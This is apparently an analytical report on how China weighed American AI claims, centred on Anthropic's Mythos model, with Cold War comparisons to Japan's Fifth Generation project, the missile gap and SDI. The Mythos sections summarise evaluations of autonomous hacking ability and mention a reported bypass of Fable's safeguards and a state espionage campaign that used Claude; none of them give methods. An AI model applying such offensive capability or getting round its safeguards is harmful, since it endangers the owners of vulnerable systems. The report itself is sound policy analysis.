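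Di therefore discounts the companies' claims heavily. He suspects that superintelligence is little more than a comforting placebo for an American industry under pressure from Chinese competitors, and he expects the AI bubble to burst before 2030. He also wants Beijing to use subsidies and diplomacy to spread cheap Chinese AI around the world, and his case for that policy is stronger if the American approach is doomed.

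Later developments weakened some of Di's evidence. He wrote that some firms had found programmers less efficient overall when AI wrote their code, and that AI might keep approaching its goal without ever reaching it. Eight months later AI was writing more than 80% of Anthropic's merged code, and within 14 months it had produced the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Lean's maintainers certified. Neither proves that superintelligence is coming, and Di could still be right about the bubble, because investors can lose money on a technology that works. But a Chinese official who had relied on his essay to judge what American models could do would have underrated them.

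Rong and Hu took AGI seriously as a danger, and Di dismissed it as a delusion. These writings show no single Chinese view of American claims, and an American analyst who quoted only one of them could make Beijing look either alarmed or indifferent.

### Is Beijing racing to AGI?

In the spring of 2023 the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership, called for the development of *tongyong rengong zhineng*. The phrase can mean either "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) or "general-purpose AI", which is AI that can do many kinds of task. In April 2025 ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, presented the resulting dispute as a dialogue between someone who believes China is racing to build AGI and a sceptic.

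The believer in the dialogue argues that the Politburo must have had AGI in mind, because everyone was talking about it after ChatGPT. The sceptic replies that an article in People's Daily, the party's newspaper, soon explained the phrase as AI that handles several tasks, as opposed to specialised AI. The industry ministry then funded projects under the same heading that aimed for data centres of just 1,024 processors by 2025, while American companies were building clusters about a hundred times as large.

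Spending is stronger evidence that China takes American claims about AGI seriously, but the sums are modest by American standards and not all for AI. In January 2025 the Bank of China announced 1 trillion yuan (about $140 billion) for AI over five years, and Alibaba later announced $52 billion over three years for cloud and AI infrastructure. Alibaba's chief executive said its ultimate goal was AGI. The bank's commitment averages $28 billion a year and also covers robots, new materials and biological manufacturing. Alibaba's averages about $17.5 billion a year, while Amazon alone spent $78 billion on capital projects in 2024.

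The two sides disagree most about chips. If American export controls keep China from building giant clusters, the absence of such clusters is weak evidence of what Beijing wants. The sceptic answers that China added more than a million AI chips in 2024, enough for several clusters of 100,000, but scattered them among small and often idle data centres, which suggests a lack of central direction. But Lin Junyang, who led the team behind Alibaba's Qwen models, said in January 2026 that American laboratories had ten to a hundred times as much computing power as Chinese ones. Chinese companies that wanted to build AGI felt short of chips.

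The government's treatment of its own companies is stronger evidence of its views than its speeches. Baidu demonstrated its ERNIE chatbot in March 2023 but had to wait months for new regulations and a licence before releasing it to the public. The government would have had little reason to hold back one of its leading companies if it thought AGI was close and the winner would take everything. ChinaTalk judged that the sceptic had the better case, especially about government policy, but warned that its evidence dated from early 2025.

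Johnson (2025) made the opposing case that October in the Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy*, arguing that spreading AI through the economy and advancing the frontier are parts of one strategy. The state builds computing centres, funds research and sets standards, and it expects companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance to turn breakthroughs into products. The translator of the PLA Daily article objects that much of Johnson's evidence consists of uses of the ambiguous phrase, which usually fit "general-purpose AI" better. (Rong and Hu avoided the ambiguity by switching to the English letters "AGI".) Johnson's point about institutions doesn't depend on the translation, and it is a good reason not to assume that a government interested in applications has no interest in the frontier. But it doesn't show that there is a race, which would require urgency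 as well as interest.

Official documents over the next few months moved only slightly toward Johnson's position. The AI+ plan of August 2025 had set adoption targets of 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030, and didn't mention AGI. The Five-Year Plan of March 2026 included its line about exploring paths to AGI. Chinese ministries and local governments take their priorities from such plans, so even one line may attract research money. But "exploring" is cautious wording, and a government that had decided to race would more likely have set a deadline or named someone to run the project.

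### What leaders hear in private

All of this evidence is public, but Chinese leaders also receive secret reports. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher who found little sign of a state-led AGI effort in 2025, acknowledged that he could not see into China's defence sector. Even unclassified briefings seldom become public. Tan's 2018 lecture, translated as *Read What Top Chinese Officials Are Hearing About AI Competition and Policy*, is an exception. But Tan was a scientist at the Chinese Academy of Sciences addressing senior legislators, and an intelligence officer briefing Xi Jinping might have said something quite different.

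Censorship makes a lack of Chinese media coverage harder to interpret. Officials forbade Chinese websites to stream Ke Jie's match against AlphaGo live, perhaps because Google was involved, but the PLA was studying the program intently at the time. PLA Daily reviews its articles for agreement with the party's positions, so Rong and Hu's page shows that the army was willing to let officers discuss AGI, but not that Xi had read it or agreed.

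A programme on the scale of Stargate would be much harder to hide than a briefing, because it would need hundreds of thousands of chips, new power supplies and many of the country's best researchers. So the scattered chips are better evidence against a crash programme than the absence of the word AGI from official documents. But the scattered chips can't rule out a smaller secret project.

American executives spent the three years after ChatGPT's release predicting that AGI was near, and some said openly that America had to get there before China. As far as outsiders can tell, Beijing had not responded with a crash programme by the time Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April 2026. This counts against the idea that company claims easily provoke a rival government. The evidence is weaker, though, because China could not get all the chips it wanted, so it may have wanted to race but lacked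 the means.

Chinese decision-makers seem to have reacted more strongly to AI systems they could see working. AlphaGo prompted generals to attend seminars within months. Allen Zhu, a prominent Chinese investor, called believers in AGI "delusional" in 2024, although OpenAI had been forecasting it for years. He began to waver in February 2025, after DeepSeek released a model he could try.

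## What did the Mythos announcement of April 2026 show?

When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, it gave access to only about 50 organisations, none of them Chinese, and said the model's skill at computer security made a public release too risky. Chinese officials had no chance to try the model. Foreign governments had to decide how much of Anthropic's account to believe when they could check very little of it.

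Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) claimed that AI models could now "surpass all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities", and that Mythos had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Eleven partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and more than 40 other organisations would use the model to repair their own software, sharing up to $100 million of free use.

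Anthropic said it limited access because the same skill serves attackers and defenders. It expected other developers to build similar models soon, so it wanted the owners of important software to have a head start. It also said it had not yet developed safeguards that could block the most dangerous uses. A foreign intelligence service would also have noticed Anthropic's statements that it had been discussing the model's "offensive and defensive cyber capabilities" with American officials and that the United States and its allies must keep a "decisive lead" in AI.

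The company's researchers published technical evidence the same day in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026). They described a few flaws that maintainers had already repaired, including one that had survived for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. But more than 99% of the flaws were still open to attack, so the researchers withheld the details and admitted that this made some of their claims "difficult to verify".

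The researchers offered two partial substitutes. For some of the withheld findings, they published a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a file. The code changes if anyone alters the file, so when Anthropic releases the document, anyone can recompute the code and confirm that the company had written exactly that text by April. The researchers promised to release each document within 135 days of reporting the flaw. A hash cannot show that a flaw is serious, so they also had outside contractors review 198 of the reports. The contractors agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of cases. Anthropic sent them the findings it rated most severe, not a random sample, so the agreement rate may not hold for the thousands they had not seen.

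### The case that it was marketing

Sam Altman accused Anthropic of "fear-based marketing", according to Neowin's *Sam Altman says Anthropic's using fear-based marketing to promote Mythos*. Altman runs Anthropic's main competitor, so he also gained from being believed. The computer scientist Newport made a better argument in *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?*, responding to the columnist Thomas Friedman, who had told New York Times readers that if such a tool became widely available, every criminal, terrorist group and small country could hack any major infrastructure.

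Newport pointed out that the skill was not new. In 2024, researchers had used GPT-4 to exploit known flaws, and Anthropic had said that its previous model, Opus 4.6, found more than 500 previously unknown flaws. Mythos scored 83.1% on one security benchmark, compared with 66.6% for Opus 4.6, an improvement Newport considered solid but incremental. A much-publicised attack on the Firefox browser had worked only with some common security features switched off. Outside researchers reported that small, cheap open-weight models could identify several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased.

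Other critics suggested motives for the announcement. *Against credulous AI hype* suggests that, before its stock market listing, Anthropic wanted to build excitement about a model that was not ready to release. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end* reports a suspicion that the company lacked the computing power to serve more customers. It also mentions a precedent from 2019, when OpenAI described GPT-2, a very weak model by today's standards, as too dangerous to release. On this view, Anthropic's explanation for withholding the model also made it sound more powerful. Newport advised readers to discount AI companies' claims almost entirely until someone independent had checked them.

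Some of Newport's evidence was weaker than it looked. He cited the chief executive of Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, and the security researcher Stanislav Fort as separate sources on the small models. A reader commented below the essay that the chief executive had only been quoting Fort's experiment. If so, this was circular reporting. The reader also quoted a caveat from Fort's company, AISLE. Its testers had given the small models the faulty code directly, often with hints, while Mythos had started from whole programs. The small models therefore had the much easier task of recognising a flaw that someone had pointed to, rather than finding it themselves.

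The rise from 66.6% to 83.1% is also larger than it seems, because it roughly halved the failure rate, from 33.4% to 16.9%. In the Firefox test, Opus 4.6 produced two working exploits (code that takes advantage of a flaw) in several hundred attempts, while Mythos produced 181. The disabled security features make these results weaker evidence about real attacks, but they don't explain why Mythos did so much better.

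Not every independent observer was sceptical. On the day of the announcement, the programmer Willison (2026) wrote in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing* that the restriction "sounds necessary to me".

### What government testers found

Better evidence came from Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests frontier models. UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level "capture the flag" challenges, in which a model must break into a deliberately flawed system to retrieve hidden text. No model could complete any challenge at that level before April 2025.

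The institute also tested Mythos on The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos was the first model to complete it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. Mythos failed a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which involves industrial control systems.

Both simulations were easier than a real attack because the networks had no active defenders, the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms, and it started with access to the network. The institute concluded that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own, which is far short of Friedman's "any major infrastructure". It could not say whether Mythos would succeed against well-defended systems.

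In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10. Ten attempts leave a lot of uncertainty, since a model that succeeds three times could have a true success rate from about 7% to 65%.

The change of version matters more than the small numbers. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) explains that some early tests used an internal version that was close to GPT-5.5, while Anthropic's partners received a much stronger one in April. People who said Mythos was no better than GPT-5.5 were often right about the version they had results for. An analyst who treated the first British test as final would have underestimated the model Anthropic was supplying.

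The American government's testers at CAISI published their own scores in July, as comparisons in *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), a report on a Chinese model. The table gives the report's percentages for security and software.

| Benchmark | Task | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Building exploits for known flaws in a browser component | 57.2 | 40.7 | 21.4 |
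| CTF Archive Diamond | Capture-the-flag challenges | 65.6 | 70.5 | 39.3 |
| PortBench | Rewriting programs in another programming language | 80.1 | 78.0 | 41.7 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing reported bugs in real software | 89.6 | 81.0 | 75.3 |

Mythos's lead on ExploitBench is more than ten times the standard error of the difference, too large to be due to chance. GPT-5.5's lead on the capture-the-flag challenges is only about 1.3 times the standard error and could easily be due to chance. CAISI turned off the outer safeguards on the American models, so these scores measure what the models can do rather than what the public could get them to do.

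### Which claims held up?

| Anthropic's claim in April | Verdict | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| A leap in exploiting flaws | Confirmed | A large lead in CAISI's and Epoch AI's comparisons |
| A leap in finding flaws | Qualified | Earlier models were already good at it |
| Better than all but the most skilled humans | Qualified | Supported by a partner's experience, but not by a direct contest |
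| Thousands of serious flaws found | Qualified | Contractors had reviewed only 198 reports |
| Similar abilities would soon spread | Qualified | GPT-5.5 came close within weeks, but GLM-5.2 was well behind in July |
| The consequences could be severe | Untested | No published test used a defended network |
| Danger was the reason for limiting access | Untested | Outsiders cannot observe the company's motives |

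Epoch AI combined about 15 benchmarks and estimated that Mythos Preview was roughly seven months ahead of the previous trend in exploiting flaws, with a 90% range of three to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some of the benchmark scores came from the companies themselves, but CAISI's result on ExploitBench points the same way.

The evidence on finding flaws is more mixed. At 21 large organisations, the number of serious flaws on public record was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. The new model or the $100 million of free searching may have caused this rise. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, judged Mythos as good as elite security researchers. But in curl, a heavily audited program that other AI tools had already scanned, Mythos found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it did better than the earlier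 tools. Epoch AI concludes that Mythos's advantage in finding flaws is probably that it raises fewer false alarms and better judges which flaws matter.

Anthropic's warning of severe consequences remains untested, even though millions of people have since used a related model. On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5, which is Mythos with safeguards that pass risky requests to a weaker model. If nothing terrible happens while those safeguards work, that is weak evidence about what would happen without them. The public version of GPT-5.5 also has safeguards, so its uneventful launch is not strong evidence against the warning.

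Fable's release fits Anthropic's statement in April that it would limit access only until it had better safeguards. In October, Anthropic opened the latest Mythos model to more security professionals, with three levels of access. But a company that wanted publicity could have followed the same schedule. For an intelligence estimate, the company's motive matters less than the model's capability. Anyone who followed Newport's advice in April should have changed their mind once the government results appeared.

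### Washington's restrictions in June

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order asking companies to submit powerful models for government testing up to 30 days before release. On 12 June, three days after Fable 5's release, the Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, a slightly improved successor to Mythos Preview. The ban covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic employees, so the company shut off both models for everyone. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that an American official confirmed the department's letter to the press.

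The letter did not explain the security concern in detail. The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) reports that Amazon had told the White House about a way around Fable's safeguards. O'Brien, an editor at The Verge, relayed a Semafor report that officials also feared a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos. The White House did not confirm this.

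In April, Anthropic benefited if people thought its model's abilities were extraordinary, but in June it needed officials to think that the abilities exposed by the bypass were ordinary. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) said that the bypass had revealed only minor, already known flaws, and that GPT-5.5 and other public models could find them too. The April and June claims could both be true, since the June statement was about a few results from a safeguarded model. But a foreign analyst who read only one of them would have been misled about Mythos.

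Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) describes how quickly the policy changed. On 26 June the government let selected American organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the restrictions. Fable went back on public sale the next day. The ban was only weak evidence about what Mythos could do, because the Trump administration was also in a legal battle with Anthropic over military use of its models, and the Stimson Center notes that officials could use such controls to discipline a company. A rival might nonetheless take the ban as proof that Washington had secret evidence of the model's power.

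### How China reacted

Chinese commentators were less sceptical than many Western ones. ChinaTalk's *Claude Mythos*, a collection of translated reactions, found few who openly doubted the model's abilities, even though Claude has been nicknamed "anti-China AI" because Anthropic supports export controls. The commentators were more cynical about the company's motives. Founder Park, a publication for entrepreneurs, imagined Anthropic collecting protection money from firms that needed defending, and a popular technology account saw the limited release partly as a display of pricing power. These writers thought Anthropic could have a commercial motive and still be telling the truth about the model.

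Analysts in China at the consulting firm IDC worried most about exclusion. They wrote that Anthropic's partners would learn of flaws early, while Chinese firms using the same open-source software would have to find them on their own. This was partly overstated, because anyone can install a fix once the maintainers publish it. But Chinese firms would still be exposed for longer, and they could not use Mythos to check their own software.

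While Mythos was still closed to the public, a representative of a Chinese think tank asked Anthropic for access at a private meeting in Singapore, and the company refused. TelecomLive's *‘Chinese request’ to Anthropic for the AI model that has scared banks*, which summarises a New York Times report, says the exchange alarmed the White House. American officials told the Times that Beijing had almost certainly approved the request. The officials did not say how they knew, but if they were right, the Chinese government wanted the model within weeks of hearing about it.

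Chinese companies soon found the announcement useful. Three people familiar with the thinking of DeepSeek's chief executive told The Information that Mythos had persuaded him to seek outside investors for the first time, and DeepSeek raised $7.4 billion. AsiaOne's *China's 360 says it has developed tools to match Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the security firm 360 said on 24 June it had built domestic tools to match Mythos. Shen's *Mutually assured disruption* (2026) reports that 360's founder, Zhou Hongyi, called Mythos a "cyber nuclear weapon" that China could not leave in American hands alone. Zhou sells security products, so he gained from making Mythos sound frightening and from claiming to have matched it.

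The Chinese government said little in public until September. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* cites a Reuters report of 7 July that regulators were considering limits on foreign access to China's best models. In August, Bloomberg reported that officials in Beijing were anxious that the United States could use Mythos as an offensive weapon, and that they questioned why Anthropic denied China access for normal purposes. The Bloomberg report relied on unnamed people, and other outlets repeated it without adding independent evidence. OODA Loop's *China is getting more anxious about Mythos before Trump meets Xi* reproduces Bloomberg's opening, which describes China as "growing anxious", while The Next Web's *China champions open AI to the world* uses the stronger word "afraid" in its headline.

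The same report said that Chinese officials were preparing countermeasures, such as sanctions or adding American AI firms to China's list of restricted entities. The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, reported that these plans were for use if Washington acted against Chinese AI companies, and that Beijing had no immediate plans to act against Anthropic. The plans are therefore not evidence of a response to Mythos. The American treasury secretary had raised the possibility of sanctions on Chinese AI companies in July, over alleged theft of intellectual property. Since Anthropic does not operate in China, penalties would have done it little harm.

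Better evidence of official concern came in September, when Chen Yixin, the minister of state security and head of China's main civilian intelligence service, published an article in the journal of the country's internet regulator. *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026) reports that Chen named Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in hacking, without alleging that anyone had used either against China. But hacking was only one of the six AI risks he listed, and the first was the threat to political security, including from rumours written with AI.

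Some Chinese complaints about Anthropic concerned matters other than Mythos. *Anthropic hits back after China warns of Claude Code ‘backdoor’ risks* (Chow, 2026) reports that in July the Chinese government warned of security risks in older versions of Claude Code, the company's programming tool. In late August, an account linked to the state broadcaster accused Claude of covert monitoring, according to *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026). In September, the foreign ministry objected to Dario Amodei's call for Washington to curb Chinese AI. An analyst who treated every complaint about the company as evidence of fear of Mythos would overestimate how much the model worried Beijing.

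### What moved Beijing?

The June restrictions came too late to have started the Chinese reaction, since IDC's analysts had already issued warnings and the think tank had probably already asked for access. The restrictions also changed little for Chinese users, whom Anthropic excluded anyway, and the US government had lifted them weeks before Bloomberg described officials' anxiety. They may have convinced some Chinese officials that their American counterparts took Mythos seriously. The Chinese discussion of limiting foreign access to domestic models, which became public a week after the restrictions ended, looks more like a direct response to them.

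China clearly reacted to Anthropic's words, since commentators had little else to go on in the first days. But years of American predictions about AGI had not produced a comparable response. Unlike those predictions, the announcement described something a model could already do, and gave examples in open-source software that a Chinese programmer could examine. Apple, Google and Microsoft had also agreed to use the model on their own products, so they presumably thought it was useful.

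There is little public evidence that Chinese officials relied on the British or American tests. Chen did mention an OpenAI model alongside Mythos, which is consistent with the tests, where OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was Mythos's closest rival. He would have had less reason to mention OpenAI if he had been reacting only to Anthropic's publicity.

The refusal of access best explains the complaint that Bloomberg's sources made. Without access, China could not use the model to repair its own systems or measure the model for itself, so officials had to plan around other people's descriptions. Anthropic had already barred Chinese-controlled companies from its services in 2025, but many people in China had found ways to use Claude anyway. Mythos was harder to obtain and mattered more to national defence.

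Beijing also had reason to worry even if it did not trust Anthropic. Axios' *Trump's China trip revives debate on global AI guardrails* (2026) reported in May that the National Security Agency, which conducts much of America's electronic spying, was already testing Mythos. Chatham House cites reports that Anthropic's engineers were helping the agency use it in operations against adversaries. Anthropic had accused Beijing in November 2025 of using Claude to automate parts of an espionage campaign, so Chinese hackers may also have known from experience what such models could do.

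Most likely, the announcement drew attention to a real capability, and China's lack of access to the model, combined with American intelligence's interest in it, turned that attention into concern. Outsiders cannot separate these causes with much confidence, because one company's decisions produced several of them at once. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 offers a partial comparison. It was nearly as capable on some tests and was on public sale, but the reported anxiety in August centred on Mythos, which China could not get.

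## What happened when states acted on earlier technical overclaims?

The Chinese government's records on Mythos are secret, so outsiders can only guess how its officials weighed Anthropic's claims. Archives and interviews provide much more evidence about three Cold War episodes. In the late 1950s the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted of long-range missiles, most of which did not exist. In the early 1980s Japan announced that it would build computers that could reason and talk. In 1983 President Ronald Reagan launched research into a shield against nuclear missiles, the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), whose promoters claimed far more than they could show.

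| | Japan's computers | Soviet missiles | SDI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who made the claim | The industry ministry, then an American professor | Khrushchev | Reagan and some weapons scientists |
| What they stood to gain | Technological leadership; research money | Prestige and bargaining power | Political support; laboratory budgets |
| How it reached the rival | A conference, a book, testimony to Congress | Speeches and private talks with US officials | A presidential address and public debate |
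| What the rival did | Paid for programmes of its own | Planned for hundreds of missiles | Expanded its own weapons research, then planned cheap countermeasures |
| When the truth came out | 1989 to 1992 | 1961 | Soviet experts had doubts early; leaders were reassured by 1987 |

These cases are famous because the claims were inflated and governments responded. They cannot be used to estimate a rate of error because they leave out inflated claims that officials ignored and true claims that they dismissed.

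### Japan promises machines that think

In October 1981, Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry held a conference to announce what it counted as the fifth generation of computers, according to *Introduction to the fifth generation*. The ten-year project began in 1982. The Los Angeles Times' *'Fifth-Generation Computer' Makes U.S. Debut* (1989) describes it as an effort comparable to the American moon landing, meant to produce a machine that could "think, talk and respond to voice commands". Americans had some reason to take the project seriously, because Japanese firms had overtaken American ones in memory chips within a decade.

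The project's best-known promoter in the United States was Edward Feigenbaum, a computer scientist at Stanford. In 1983 he and the science writer Pamela McCorduck published *The Fifth Generation*, which urged Washington to respond on the scale of the moon programme. The Christian Science Monitor's *The great race* repeated the prospect of machines "capable of intelligent reasoning" within ten years. A less friendly reviewer, an academic at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, pointed out in The New York Review of Books that Feigenbaum had co-founded two companies that sold AI software.

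Feigenbaum also took his warning to a House committee. In *Strategic Computing*, a history of the American response, Roland and Shiman (2002) write that other computer scientists called him "chicken little" but Congress believed him. He recommended that the country turn to the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which had long funded his work.

DARPA's leaders did not share his alarm. Robert Cooper, the director, and Robert Kahn, who ran its computing office, went to Japan and concluded that the Japanese were far behind in AI and had chosen the wrong technical path. But they wanted money for a large computing programme, and the Japanese threat helped them get it. "We trundled out the Japanese as the arch-enemies," Cooper later told the historians. He said he had gone to Japan to collect material for this argument. When he asked Congress for $50 million to start the programme,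 a senior committee aide urged him to spend much more.

Cooper and Kahn had therefore judged the rival correctly, but they introduced the mistake into policy by giving legislators a more frightening picture. An accurate intelligence estimate would not have corrected Congress's view if the officials who had it also had a reason not to share it.

Congress approved the Strategic Computing programme in December 1983. DARPA's plan for it, *Strategic Computing* (1983), put the cost at about $600 million for the first five years and promised self-driving military vehicles, a computerised assistant for pilots and a system to help manage naval battles. American companies had meanwhile set up a research consortium, the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC). *Project START* describes MCC, Britain's Alvey programme and Europe's ESPRIT as answers to the same Japanese challenge.

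| Programme | Period | Spending |
|---|---|---|
| Fifth Generation | 1982–1992 | About $400 million |
| Strategic Computing | 1983–1993 | $1 billion on top of DARPA's existing computer research |
| MCC | First eight years from 1983 | $300 million |

The two American programmes together cost about three times as much as the Japanese one. Japan's announcement was one of several causes of this spending. Kahn already thought chips, computer design and AI were ready for a large investment, Reagan was rapidly increasing the defence budget, and American chip makers were losing sales to real Japanese products. As with AlphaGo and China's AI plan, the foreign project probably enlarged or sped up programmes their supporters already wanted.

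Americans saw the results in October 1989, when the Japanese demonstrated a machine the size of two refrigerators at a laboratory near Chicago. The machine could not talk, and by then the project had largely given up on understanding language. It had 16 parallel processors, and the largest version in Japan had 64, while the original plan had called for 1,000. Kazuhiro Fuchi, the project's head, said that parallel processing was now the main goal and that progress towards it was very satisfactory.

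Watkins's *The Fifth Generation Project in Japan* reprints a June 1992 New York Times report on the project's end. The project had missed many of its goals, and the computer industry had moved in a different direction. The government offered to give the software away to anyone, including foreigners. "Ten years ago we faced criticism of being too reckless," Fuchi said, adding that people now complained that the project had failed to achieve such grand goals.

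Some specialists judged the project more favorably. Computer scientists at the 1989 demonstration thought the Japanese led the world in parts of their field, and Treleaven, in *Report on the Success of Japan's Fifth Generation Project*, praised the way Japan had gathered experts and agreed on a plan. The newspaper also credited the project with training hundreds or perhaps thousands of engineers. Ishikawa (1993), in *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project*, counts only around 100 young engineers employed on the project, which cost ¥54.15 billion ($417 million). The MIT reviewer was nearly right in 1983 when he predicted "some remarkable hardware" but nothing far ahead of American designs.

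Strategic Computing did not produce machine intelligence either, although Roland and Shiman credit it with some remarkable technical successes. Congress had funded it in response to an earlier overclaim, and its own goals were overclaimed too. Both programmes were right that computers could talk and reason, which is now common, but they were wrong about the method. They were also decades too early, which was a large error for a government budgeting for the 1980s.

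Of the three cases, this one most resembles today's AI claims. The promises were vague enough for Fuchi to change the goal and report success, much as Altman changed his criteria for AGI. Feigenbaum, like Altman in his 2017 talks with intelligence officials, warned Washington about an Asian rival and recommended spending that could benefit his own field. But Feigenbaum was describing a real project that he had visited, while Altman produced no evidence for the project he described.

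The Fifth Generation was also easier to check than a private AI laboratory. It had a public ten-year deadline, its researchers published in journals, and DARPA's leaders could visit. Even so, six years passed between Congress's decision and the demonstration.

### The missile gap

The Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) in August 1957 and used the same type of rocket to launch the Sputnik satellite that October. Many Americans came to believe that the Soviet Union would soon have far more ICBMs than the United States, a difference known as the "missile gap". The CIA's *History of the "Missile Gap"* (1970), which contains a 1968 internal review by the CIA official Howard Stoertz, gives the figures from successive national estimates.

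| Date of estimate | Estimated Soviet strength | For what date |
|---|---|---|
| December 1957 | Possibly 500 ICBMs | Mid-1960 to mid-1961 |
| February 1960 | 140–200 launchers | Mid-1961 |
| September 1961 | 10–25 launchers | September 1961 |

If the last figure was right, the 1960 estimate was about six to 20 times too high. Stoertz notes that even the 10–25 figure was somewhat high.

Khrushchev encouraged the error. According to the declassified estimate of September 1961, published as the State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), Soviet propaganda had "assiduously cultivated an image of great ICBM strength". But Stoertz lists Khrushchev's statements, including private remarks to American officials, as only one of several influences. Sputnik was a real achievement, and the Soviet Union had already made fast progress with shorter-range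 missiles. It had also cut back its long-range bomber programme, apparently to concentrate on missiles.

American analysts monitored the missile's test firings and could estimate its range, accuracy and reliability with some confidence, but they knew very little about how many the Soviets were building. Sherman Kent, the CIA's head of estimates, drafted a briefing in February 1961 that called the evidence on production and deployment "fragmentary and equivocal". He wrote that analysts would have preferred to give no numbers, but felt they had to because the threat was so serious.

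Analysts filled the gap in their evidence by reasoning about what a sensible Soviet government would do. ICBMs would be very valuable to Moscow and Soviet industry could make them, so the analysts projected a large and steady build-up. They did not change their minds when they found no launch sites, because the country was vast and secretive. Soviet leaders had decided, probably in 1958, to deploy only a few of the cumbersome first missiles and wait for a better model. Analysts made a similar mistake about Iraq in 2002.

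The US Air Force often argued for higher estimates of Soviet forces than the rest of the intelligence community, and the Army for lower ones. The Air Force operated America's bombers and ICBMs, so a larger Soviet threat strengthened its case for more of them. The Army competed with it for money and had the opposite incentive, so the Army's better record does not show that its analysts were less self-interested. Some Air Force officers surely believed their figures. They kept their estimates high after the evidence changed, putting the number of Soviet launchers at about 50 in mid-1961 and projecting 250 by mid-1963. The other agencies expected 75 to 125 by mid-1963.

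John F. Kennedy campaigned on the missile gap in 1960, and early in 1961 he sped up the Polaris programme of missile-carrying submarines. The correction came only months later. The CIA's *What was the Missile Gap?* attributes the correction to new technology and aerial and satellite photography. Weapons and Warfare, a military history site, dates a run of successful Corona spy satellite flights from the summer of 1961. It adds that Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet officer spying for the West, had also described problems with the Soviet ICBM programme. His reports had little effect at first because they contradicted what analysts expected and nobody yet knew how far to trust him.

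After the new evidence, the analysts kept their estimate of 250–300 launchers for medium-range missiles, most of them within reach of Europe, and held it with more confidence. Anyone who dismissed all Soviet missile claims because of the ICBM news would have badly underrated the danger to Britain, France and West Germany. Khrushchev admitted years later that the first ICBM had been "only a symbolic counterthreat", according to Weapons and Warfare.

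Khrushchev was a head of government trying to impress a rival, whereas an AI company usually wants to impress investors and customers. Analysts could only guess what Khrushchev hoped to gain from a particular boast, but they can look up what a company is selling and when it needs to raise money.

AI capabilities are also harder to assess from the available evidence than missile deployments were. In 1960 analysts could observe the missile's performance but not the number deployed. They could eventually count launchers in satellite photographs, but no photograph can show how good an unreleased AI model is. Even for missiles, the photographs were incomplete. In September 1961 analysts thought they had good coverage of little more than half of the areas where ICBMs were most likely to be, which is one reason they still gave a range.

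### Reagan's missile shield

Reagan announced his missile defence plan on 23 March 1983, "encouraged by recent experiments with beam weapons", according to Physics Today's *The Strategic Offense Initiative*. The most inflated claims concerned the X-ray laser, which was meant to draw its power from a nuclear explosion in space and never became a weapon. In December 1983 the physicist Edward Teller, who had co-founded the Livermore laboratory developing it, wrote to Reagan's science adviser that the laser was ready for engineering. Roy Woodruff, who ran weapons research at Livermore, thought this badly overstated the results and drafted a correction, but the laboratory's director would not let him send it.

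In June 1984, after three failures, an Army interceptor hit a dummy warhead over the Pacific. The New York Times reported in 1993 that officials had rigged the test to deceive Moscow. The General Accounting Office, Congress's auditor, reported in 1994 that the Army had planned to fake a hit with explosives if the interceptor passed close to the target. It concluded that the Army had dropped this plan before the successful test, so the hit was real. But the Army had also heated the target and turned it side-on, which made it easier to detect and the test easier than it looked.

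Some of the Pentagon's technical leaders doubted SDI. Cooper, still at DARPA, believed the technologies would not succeed in his lifetime and moved as many of them as he could out of his agency. Roland and Shiman also found that the programme was mostly a new name for old work. Existing missile defence research came to $1.6 billion, and the government added $400 million to bring the total to a figure that suited Reagan's rhetoric.

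The best evidence for the Soviet side comes from Podvig's *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War?*, which uses the papers of Vitalii Kataev, an adviser to the Communist Party official in charge of the defence industry. The papers support a different account from that of SDI's admirers, who say it helped to win the Cold War by confronting Moscow with a race it could not afford.

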